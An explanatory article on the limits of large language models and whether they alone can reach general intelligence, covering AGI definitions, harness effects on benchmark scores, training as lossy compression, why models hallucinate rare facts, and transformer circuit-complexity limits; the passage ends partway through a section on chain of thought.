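# Limits of large language models and whether they can reach general intelligence alone

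## What the claim says and what counts as a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. LLMs underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that write software. Many researchers think LLMs have limits that more training will not soon remove. They expect that general intelligence, loosely the ability to learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, will need something besides LLMs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is a prominent proponent of this view. He told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that the field first needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Four scholars at the University of California San Diego disagreed in *Nature* the same year, arguing that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

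People who disagree about whether language models alone can reach general intelligence are often looking at the same test results. They differ over what counts as a language model, how strictly they mean "cannot", and what general intelligence would be.

### How developers build and use a language model

Software first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers that the network can process. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" 0.6, "hob" 0.2 and "piano" almost nothing. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so that an answer comes out one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the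 ones before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, raises this product for real text. An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly changes the weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) to raise that token's probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes up to trillions of examples, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

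This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on the web. Developers therefore train it further by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. People can supply the reward by rating answers. For verifiable tasks, such as a formal proof or a program with tests, a computer can supply it, so nobody has to write an example solution.

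Developers also train models to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model can build on before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube" and offered a justification for every line. A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models.

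Language models can also take inputs other than text. Developers can cut an image into small squares and convert each square into a vector of the same form as a token's. The network then processes both kinds of vector in the same way. GPT-5 takes images and sound as well as text.

In most products, the model also runs inside a harness, the software around it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe a coding agent's harness as the system prompt, the tools and the context management, which trims the conversation when it grows too long. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and input in a set format. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues. A harness can connect a model to search engines, calculators, files of notes and proof checkers this way. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5,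 with a chat interface and web access.

### Four things people call an LLM

"LLM" can therefore mean at least four things:

1. a network that only predicts text, as pre-training leaves it;
2. the same network after reinforcement learning;
3. a network that takes in images or sound as well;
4. any of these inside a harness.

A *pure* language model runs without any outside search, tools, memory store or checker. Any of the first three kinds of model can be pure.

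Whether familiar statements about limits are true depends on what "language model" means. "It only imitates what people wrote" describes a base model fairly well, but reinforcement learning also changes which tokens are likely and can favour a solution that nobody wrote down. "It has only ever had text" is false of GPT-5. "It keeps nothing from one session to the next" is true of a pure model whose weights stay fixed in use, but needs qualifying if a harness keeps notes.

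LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" contains no search. By his definition, a system is no longer a pure LLM if the model generates many candidate sequences and a second network picks the best. This makes his claim precise, but it also means that no success by such a system can count against it. Someone who calls the whole system an LLM will think the same success refutes him.

The harness's effect on a score has to be measured, and it looks large in the first comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same software-engineering test. Liu and Han also ran the same model in the same harness twice, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. Across seven models and three harnesses, a median of 13% of the hardest tasks changed outcome when the harness was swapped, and the median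 was the same when everything was rerun without a swap. No harness was best for every model, though some pairings differed a good deal. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model. They also cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

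So on tasks of this kind, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of harness. But every configuration in these comparisons has a harness. Even the simplest of Liu and Han's three gives the model a command line, which it needs to open the files it has to repair. Liu and Han found that one production harness does about as well as another, but this does not show how a pure model would have scored.

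In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system rather than the language model alone, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and the human brain has modules too. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on what engineers have put around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A test of historical memory, for example, becomes a test of web search if the system can look the answer up. This drawback is probably acceptable to someone choosing a product, but it means that a whole-system score cannot show whether language models can reach general intelligence *alone*.

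### How strong a "cannot"

The strongest form of the claim is that a language model of any size cannot be generally intelligent, even in principle. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) comes close to this. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that general intelligence has requirements at separate levels (computation, evolution and development, legal norms, and economic incentives) and that progress at one level does not carry over to the next, so scaling alone cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument treats language models as next-token predictors, the narrowest of the four meanings of the term. A reader could accept all of it and still expect general intelligence to come from several advances combined, including a language model.

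A weaker form of the claim accepts that language models alone could reach general intelligence in principle, but holds that no one could afford to get them there. LeCun argues this way about expert-written answers. He says the possible questions are endless, and covering more and more of them gets "ridiculously expensive".

A still weaker version of the claim is "not soon". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) thought a full score on their own test was unlikely within a year. That year ended in October 2026, but their project page lists no model newer than GPT-5, so their own scoring does not yet settle whether they were right. Surveys of experts also bear on this version. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites one with a median date of 2047.

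Another claim is that a language model will be useful only as a component, with other parts doing the planning, remembering or checking. This claim includes no date, so it would still be true if general intelligence arrived next year, as long as the system had and needed those other parts.

Each form of the claim requires different evidence. A single pure language model with the full range of human abilities would refute the first. Testing the second requires estimates of cost, and the third can be tested simply by waiting. Testing the fourth means removing parts from a working system and seeing what it can no longer do. Impossibility implies infeasibility, and infeasibility implies delay, but the reverse implications do not hold, though people often assume they do. For example, the fact that models failed at a task in 2024 is rather weak evidence that they must always fail at it.

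### What would count as general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. No definition has become standard since. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions, which measure different things.

The most common standard for general intelligence is human-level breadth. Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to rate systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. They call a system "competent AGI" when it matches the median *skilled* adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues instead compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties. The choice of comparison group changes the threshold a lot, since most adults cannot program at all.

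OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score systems on ten abilities, each worth ten points, and deliberately leave out physical skills. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

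| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in about two years, but the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap with "capability contortions", using very long inputs in place of memory and web search in place of reliable recall. Deciding whether such workarounds should earn points raises the question of the harness again. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current,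 expected that model to do better in a harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach the human level on every ability.

The total also depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scores 36 out of 40 points, or 90%, on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 4 out of 20 on the two kinds of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and warn that a system with 90% overall and a score of zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

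Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, see a problem beyond the choice of weights. The two philosophers treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many goals and environments, and any way of counting or weighing them is arbitrary, every formula for a single score has an about equally plausible alternative that gives a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find easy. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it, and a high IQ score doesn't show that a system has it.

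LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. In his view, human intelligence is itself specialised, a set of abilities that helped one species survive, and a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. If he is right, "general" can only mean "about as broad as a person", and whether a system meets that standard depends on which abilities are included. The claim about language models is then easier to test one ability at a time than as a whole.

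### The case that general intelligence is already here

The *Nature* comment is by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning. As Johnson describes it in the university's own account, they first argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or superhuman abilities, because no individual person would meet those standards. Nor does it require a humanlike architecture, since the human brain is only one form a thinking system can take. They then set out three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve.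 They judged that frontier models had met the first two tiers, and the second is already a higher standard than people apply to one another when judging intelligence.

They answer the common objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought less of his mind. They think industry's demands for perfect reliability or instant learning are commercial requirements that have been mistakenly included in the definition.

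This argument seems right against the claim that language models show no general intelligence *at all*, but it is weaker against someone who takes general intelligence to mean a human-level profile. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a system can be general in the sense of handling many unrelated kinds of problem and still fall far short of an ordinary adult in some of them, as GPT-5 does. The answer about Hawking does not help with memory storage, because Hawking could form new long-term memories.

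Nobody disputes that in 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Chen and his co-authors treat such performance as second-tier evidence. On the scored list, it can raise only the mathematics and reasoning scores, which together make up 20 of the 100 points, and it doesn't change the zero. It counts for little under OpenAI's definition, because hardly anyone earns a living from contest problems. Someone who holds that language models are only components will count the result as support for that view if the system sampled many attempts and selected among them.

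Aguilera Briones ran a version of this exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the list of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on how much labour AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence is now old, so the individual verdicts should not carry much weight. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss because the definitions measure different things, and it will persist until models do well on everything the definitions measure.

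## Training as lossy compression and what it discards

A language model's weights take up far less space than the text it learned from, so they cannot contain most of that text. Some critics argue that because a model is a compressed and damaged copy of the web, more training will only give a better copy. Their premise is true, and researchers can measure it fairly well, but whether their conclusion follows depends on what training discards.

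### From probabilities to bits

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how short a code for a message can be on average. In the best possible code, a token to which a model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Suppose that a model reads "The kettle is boiling" as four tokens and gives each one a (made-up) probability based on the words before it:

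| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| kettle | 1/64 | 6 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 1/2048 | 11 |

The probabilities multiply, so the bit counts add. Ordinary storage, at eight bits per character, would take 168 bits for the same sentence. A worse model, with no information about what kettles do, might give "boiling" a probability of only 1/1024, and the sentence would then take 19 bits.

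Arithmetic coding comes very close to this total in practice. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens that could come first, in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets a quarter of the interval. The encoder keeps that quarter, divides it among the possible second tokens, and continues until it has an interval of width 1/2048. It then writes down a binary fraction that picks out this interval, which takes 11 bits plus one or two for rounding. The rounding overhead doesn't grow with the length of the message, so it hardly matters for a long text. To recover the text, the decoder runs the same model, finds which token's share contains the fraction, outputs that token and repeats.

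The length of the code for a whole text is therefore

$$L(x_1,\dots,x_n)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and this is also what pre-training reduces. The training loss is the average of these terms, usually with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. When the loss falls, the same text fits into fewer bits. It cannot fall to zero, because text has some real unpredictability (its entropy), and no code can beat that on average. Even a perfect model could not know in advance what a novelist will call the heroine.

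Researchers knew of this equivalence long before chatbots. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested it on large models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They combined Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (weights), with an arithmetic coder and compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla also beat the standard image and audio formats on small patches of photographs and clips of speech, although it had been trained mainly on text. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, so it must have picked up their patterns from its context.

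These figures leave out the size of the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, while the text was only 1 GB. When Delétang and colleagues counted the weights, the compressed version came to 14,008% of the original size. The size of the weights would become negligible relative to a large enough body of text. The sender could also transmit the training program instead of the weights and let the receiver repeat the training, but that takes a great deal of computation. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), language models are still by far the best text compressors if the model's size is left out.

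### What the weights keep

The Wikipedia experiment was lossless because the encoder used extra bits whenever the next token was unlikely, which let the decoder recover every comma. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as building a code in two parts. The model holds the regularities of the text, and the coded text holds everything the model failed to predict. Developers ship a chatbot with only the model, so its weights keep only a lossy record of the training text, even though the same network can drive a lossless compressor.

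An encoder can store the kettle sentence in 11 bits so that it can be recovered exactly every time, while a chatbot sampling from the same probabilities produces it on average once in 2,048 attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which deals with copyright, accepts "compression" as technically accurate for training but warns that lay readers may take the word to mean something else, since a model is not laid out like an MP3 or a PDF.

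In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's weights can store. They generated sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random tokens can't be predicted, so a trained model could encode its training sequences in fewer bits only if it had memorized some of their content. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. The maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters and averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

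Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.5 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8\times10^{9}\times 3.5 = 2.8\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}\approx 3.5\ \text{GB}$$

or less than 0.002 bits for each token of training text. An English token averages about four characters, so 15 trillion of them come to some 60 terabytes. Even at Chinchilla's rate of 8.3%, a lossless copy would need about 5 terabytes, more than a thousand times the capacity of the weights.

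The figure of 3.5 bits per parameter is rough, because the models tested were hundreds of times smaller than the one in the example, and real text, unlike the test data, is not random. It is also a lower bound, since training might have missed a better way to pack the data. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from a different method. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. If all 16 bits in every weight stored text, 8 billion weights would hold 16 GB, and a lossless copy of the training text would still be about 300 times too big. The average also doesn't show how unevenly models store text. A passage repeated on thousands of websites may survive word for word, while most pages leave almost no trace of their own.

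Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment using web text with duplicates removed. As the training set grew past a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. With the largest sets, models completed passages from the training data word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so a correct completion showed that the passage was predictable and was no longer evidence that the model had stored it.

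### Choosing what to discard

Rate-distortion theory, which also goes back to Shannon, gives the smallest number of bits (the rate) that keeps the error from compression (the distortion) below a chosen level. That number depends on what counts as an error. MP3 files leave out frequencies that people can't hear, and JPEG files leave out fine variations of colour that people rarely notice. It is less obvious what can be left out of text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants a good answer, not a particular wording. When they asked a model to restate its answers briefly before compressing them, the result took up about 3% of the original size, half of what the full answers needed when compressed.

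Pre-training has its own measure of error, which is how badly the model predicts what comes next. The information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory that Naftali Tishby and two co-authors published in 2000, fits this case. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the text that follows, and $Z$ the network's internal representation of $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. The best representation minimises

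$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Y;Z)$$

The first term penalizes every bit that $Z$ keeps about the past, and the second rewards every bit that helps predict the future. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward. If $\beta$ is near zero, the best solution is to keep nothing, and all inputs get the same representation. As $\beta$ grows, $Z$ keeps more of the information relevant to $Y$. Keeping a detail that has no bearing on $Y$ never improves the objective, whatever the value of $\beta$. For instance, a model could discard whether a reviewer wrote "film" or "movie" if the rest of the review would be the same. In practice, "film" makes "colour" a little more likely than "color" later on, so a large model can benefit from keeping even that distinction.

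Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, tried to measure both terms in real language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout pre-training. They used the activations as $Z$; these are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. They compared every activation with 100 random directions per layer and recorded how the activations spread over those directions, first for all tokens together and then for each token separately. If the activations for "kettle" point in similar directions while those for the whole vocabulary point in many different directions, $Z$ carries a lot of information about $X$.

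The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through two phases of training. They first gained information about the following text. Then, as the loss levelled off, they slowly lost information about the preceding text and moved towards the theoretical optimum. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but drifted away from the optimum in the second. Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which measures the share of a model's information that is useful for prediction, had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The amount of useful information alone had almost no relation to the scores (0.08), so the better models in this group differed from the others mainly in carrying less useless information.

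Conklin and colleagues call this optimal compression, which is more than their measurements can support. Nobody can compute the true optimum for a full vocabulary, so they assumed a straight line on which each bit about the past gives one bit about the future. They acknowledge that this is generally looser than the real limit. They could take account of at most four tokens of context, and most of their comparisons with benchmark scores used one. Researchers had also already disagreed about whether the second phase is general. In earlier work on simpler networks, some found that it depended on a detail of the network's design, and others found that networks could generalise without it. Most importantly for recall, activations show how a model handles the passage it is given, but not which facts from training are still in the weights.

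### Why rare facts go first

Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on made-up data about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Each model learned facts that occurred more often than a threshold, which was lower for larger models. It failed on rarer facts, even after enough training and even if those facts had appeared many times. Models learned grammar and sentence patterns before any of the facts, because these patterns recur in every sentence and learning them therefore saves the most bits.

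A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the fact at rank $k$ comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and that every fact takes about the same space. A model with room for $C$ facts reduces its loss the most by storing the $C$ most frequent. The loss that remains comes from all the others:

$$\sum_{k>C}k^{-1/\alpha}\;\propto\;C^{\,1-1/\alpha}\quad\text{(approximately)}$$

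Pan and colleagues prove a result of this form for capacity in bits, under somewhat more general assumptions. Ten times the capacity cuts the loss to a tenth if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only to 56% of its original value if $\alpha$ is 0.8, because rare facts then make up more of the text. A larger model always learns more of the rare facts, but if there are infinitely many, no finite model can learn them all. The experiments used artificial data, so the thresholds don't carry over to commercial models, though the order in which facts drop out probably does.

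A bigger model would help with facts that a smaller one had no room for. Some errors would remain even with unlimited room, for separate statistical reasons. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In the 2025 paper, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

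Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion: one accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and rejects it otherwise. They then prove that

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}\;-\;\frac{|V|}{|E|}\;-\;\delta$$

The misclassification rate is measured on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, which is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps it small. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, so misclassification is rare and the formula allows a low error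 rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday never appeared in training, the model can't tell the correct date from the other 364.

A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the training data to estimate how often this happens. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the first proof, restates its result: a calibrated model hallucinates about as often as facts missing from its training data come up. This approximation is good only if the possible unseen statements far outnumber the training examples.

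So do rare facts force a model into confident errors? They do if the model has to match the distribution of text, as a base model does. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that recited true documents at random, but both would be useless as models of language. Later training can teach a model to decline, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for the fact that it often hasn't. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and honesty is worth zero. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would be worth −0.8. The statistical argument therefore sets a floor for ignorance, while the confident tone is partly something that developers have rewarded and could stop rewarding.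 (Some impossibility theorems about hallucination rest on computability instead, and they do not depend on rare facts.)

### The blurry JPEG

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known argument from compression in *The New Yorker* in 2023, when he called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". A blurry picture keeps the general shape of things and fills in the missing detail with something plausible, which is how Chiang explained the facts ChatGPT makes up. He added that the blur makes ChatGPT seem smarter, because it resembles a student who has understood the material when it paraphrases, whereas people would take it for a search engine if it quoted its sources word for word.

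Chiang's compression analogy has held up well as an account of memory, since the capacity measurements and frequency thresholds are roughly what one would expect from it. It is much weaker as an argument that language models lack understanding.

Losing detail is part of learning. A student who can repeat every worked example in a textbook but has not grasped the method has learned less than one who has forgotten the examples and kept the method. The models of Morris and colleagues started to do better on new text after the training set had outgrown their capacity, possibly because a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages share. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal study that discusses Chiang's analogy, says of the JPEG format that good lossy compression keeps the most important information and discards the least important. For a language model, the question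 is whether the information that is important for predicting text includes what reasoning needs.

Chiang himself noted in the same essay that the best way to compress a long list of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those. He did not think the model behind ChatGPT had done so, because it failed at sums with large numbers. That was a fair test in 2023, but later results count against his conclusion, at least in mathematics. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which it could not have done by interpolating between remembered answers.

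In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives a philosophical argument against the related view that language models work entirely by memorising text and looking up stored patterns. He holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone walking through the city, although it leaves out nearly everything about it. Yetman argues that the internal states of language models also meet them in at least some cases. He leaves open whether this amounts to understanding.

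Language models that compress text better also tend to perform better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how many bits per character 31 base models needed to encode web pages, program code and mathematics papers, all chosen to be too new to appear in the training data. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. In each of the three areas, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. It held across different model designs and training sets, but was much weaker when the text did not match the task, such as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages.

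This is good evidence against the idea that better compression means less ability. It doesn't show that compression produces ability, since models trained with more data and computing power would do better on both measures. The result also concerns predicting new text, which a model can do well without remembering old text. The models date from 2024 at the latest and had no later training, and a straight line through their scores cannot show where the trend stops. Benchmark scores of this sort also cannot test the broader claim, made by some people, that scientific discovery is a kind of compression.

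### What retrieval repairs

The weights of a pure language model cannot hold the exact wording of most of its training text, and they will lack many rare facts. More reasoning does not help with either. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, an answer based only on a summary of a record cannot contain more information about the record than the summary does. Likewise, an answer based only on the weights cannot contain more information about the training text than the weights do. If a model never stored a person's birthday, it has one chance in 365 of guessing it, however long it reasons. It can, however, work out the product of two large numbers that never appeared together in its training text, because the answer follows from rules that take very little space to store.

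Retrieval gets around the inequality by giving the model the record itself. Once a harness fetches a passage, the model can quote it exactly, even if none of it was in the weights. Poor exact recall and missing rare facts are therefore among the easier limits to fix from outside the model. People also look up birthdays and quotations, and few would say that this makes them less intelligent. Someone asking what language models can do alone can still count these limits against them, much as Hendrycks and colleagues gave no credit for web search in place of recall.

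Retrieving missing information and putting it into the context also has limits. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality to argue that models trained on descriptions of data cannot reason reliably about the data. It accepts that putting the record into the context works for small, self-contained tasks, but argues that this approach is limited. Retrieval also needs a source that exists and a search that finds it. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models with search. If the search finds nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know, and ordinary grading still favours guessing. A person can also look something up only after realising that it might matter. If nobody thinks to search for a rare fact that is missing from the weights, it will not come up by itself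 as the model works on a problem.

None of this shows that a language model cannot reason. If a model fails at a problem because training discarded information, it should need that information back to succeed. An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues happens to bear on this. It used problems that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got wrong and a larger Claude model got right. Haiku asked ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, Claude Opus 4.5 answered them, and Haiku tried again. On school-level word problems, it then got 23% right. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so it received no outside information, and it still got 19% right. On a set of competition problems, the control did slightly better than the version with Opus, though there were only 34 of them. A second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck, and most of the problems stayed unsolved either way. But on the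 word problems, the control achieved about four fifths of the improvement without new information, so in those cases at least, Haiku already had what it needed in its weights and had not made enough use of it the first time.

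## What a model can compute one token at a time

Haiku's second attempts succeeded partly because they let the model do more computation. The transformer, the network design used in almost every current language model, limits how much computation can go into a single token.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a small network then processes the result. A longer text requires more arithmetic per token because attention has more tokens to mix in, but the number of layers stays the same, and so does the number of operations the model can perform in sequence for each token.

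LeCun thinks this rules out proper reasoning. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" because every token gets the same amount of computation, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. He said people spend longer on harder problems.

### The limit on a single pass

Complexity theorists model machines of this kind as Boolean circuits, which consist of simple gates connected without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Roughly, these are the problems that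 many simple processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of steps, such as adding up a long column of numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve anything outside TC⁰. They replaced each layer with a small circuit and stacked the circuits. A transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

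$$3+(9+2d_{\oplus})\,d$$

where $d_{\oplus}$ is the constant depth of a circuit that adds up $n$ numbers. The input length $n$ does not appear in the formula, so a longer problem gets no more steps. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have a precision of about $\log n$ bits. With a fixed number of bits, transformers fall into an even smaller class that lacks majority gates, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

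*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a problem that is probably out of reach. Balls numbered 1 to 5 lie in order in a row, and a text lists swaps of balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The problem is to find where ball 5 ends up. The first swap puts ball 3 in first place, so the second puts ball 5 there, and the third doesn't move it. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, ball 5 would have ended up in third place. A light switch is easier to follow, because one only has to check whether the number of flips is odd, and the flips can be counted in any order.

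Tracking five balls through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this makes it a good test case, because every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If a TC⁰ circuit could do it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

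If the conjecture holds, no transformer that answers immediately can track the balls through series of swaps of every length. A particular model may well handle ten swaps, but it will fail on some longer series, and adding layers only increases the length at which it fails. The same limit applies to running program code, following who holds which coin in a story, and tracking a chess game from a list that gives only the starting and ending squares of each move.

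Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on the problem. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn it, but a recurrent network, an older design that updates an internal state at each token, learned it with a single layer. Many people expected the newer state-space models S4 and Mamba to combine the advantages of both designs. They also failed, but succeeded after a small change to their design. These results are a reason to want a different architecture for a model that must answer immediately.

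### What written steps add

Models no longer have to answer at once. A pure language model with a chain of thought can write down the order of the balls after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, which a single pass can handle, so tracking a thousand swaps takes a thousand lines.

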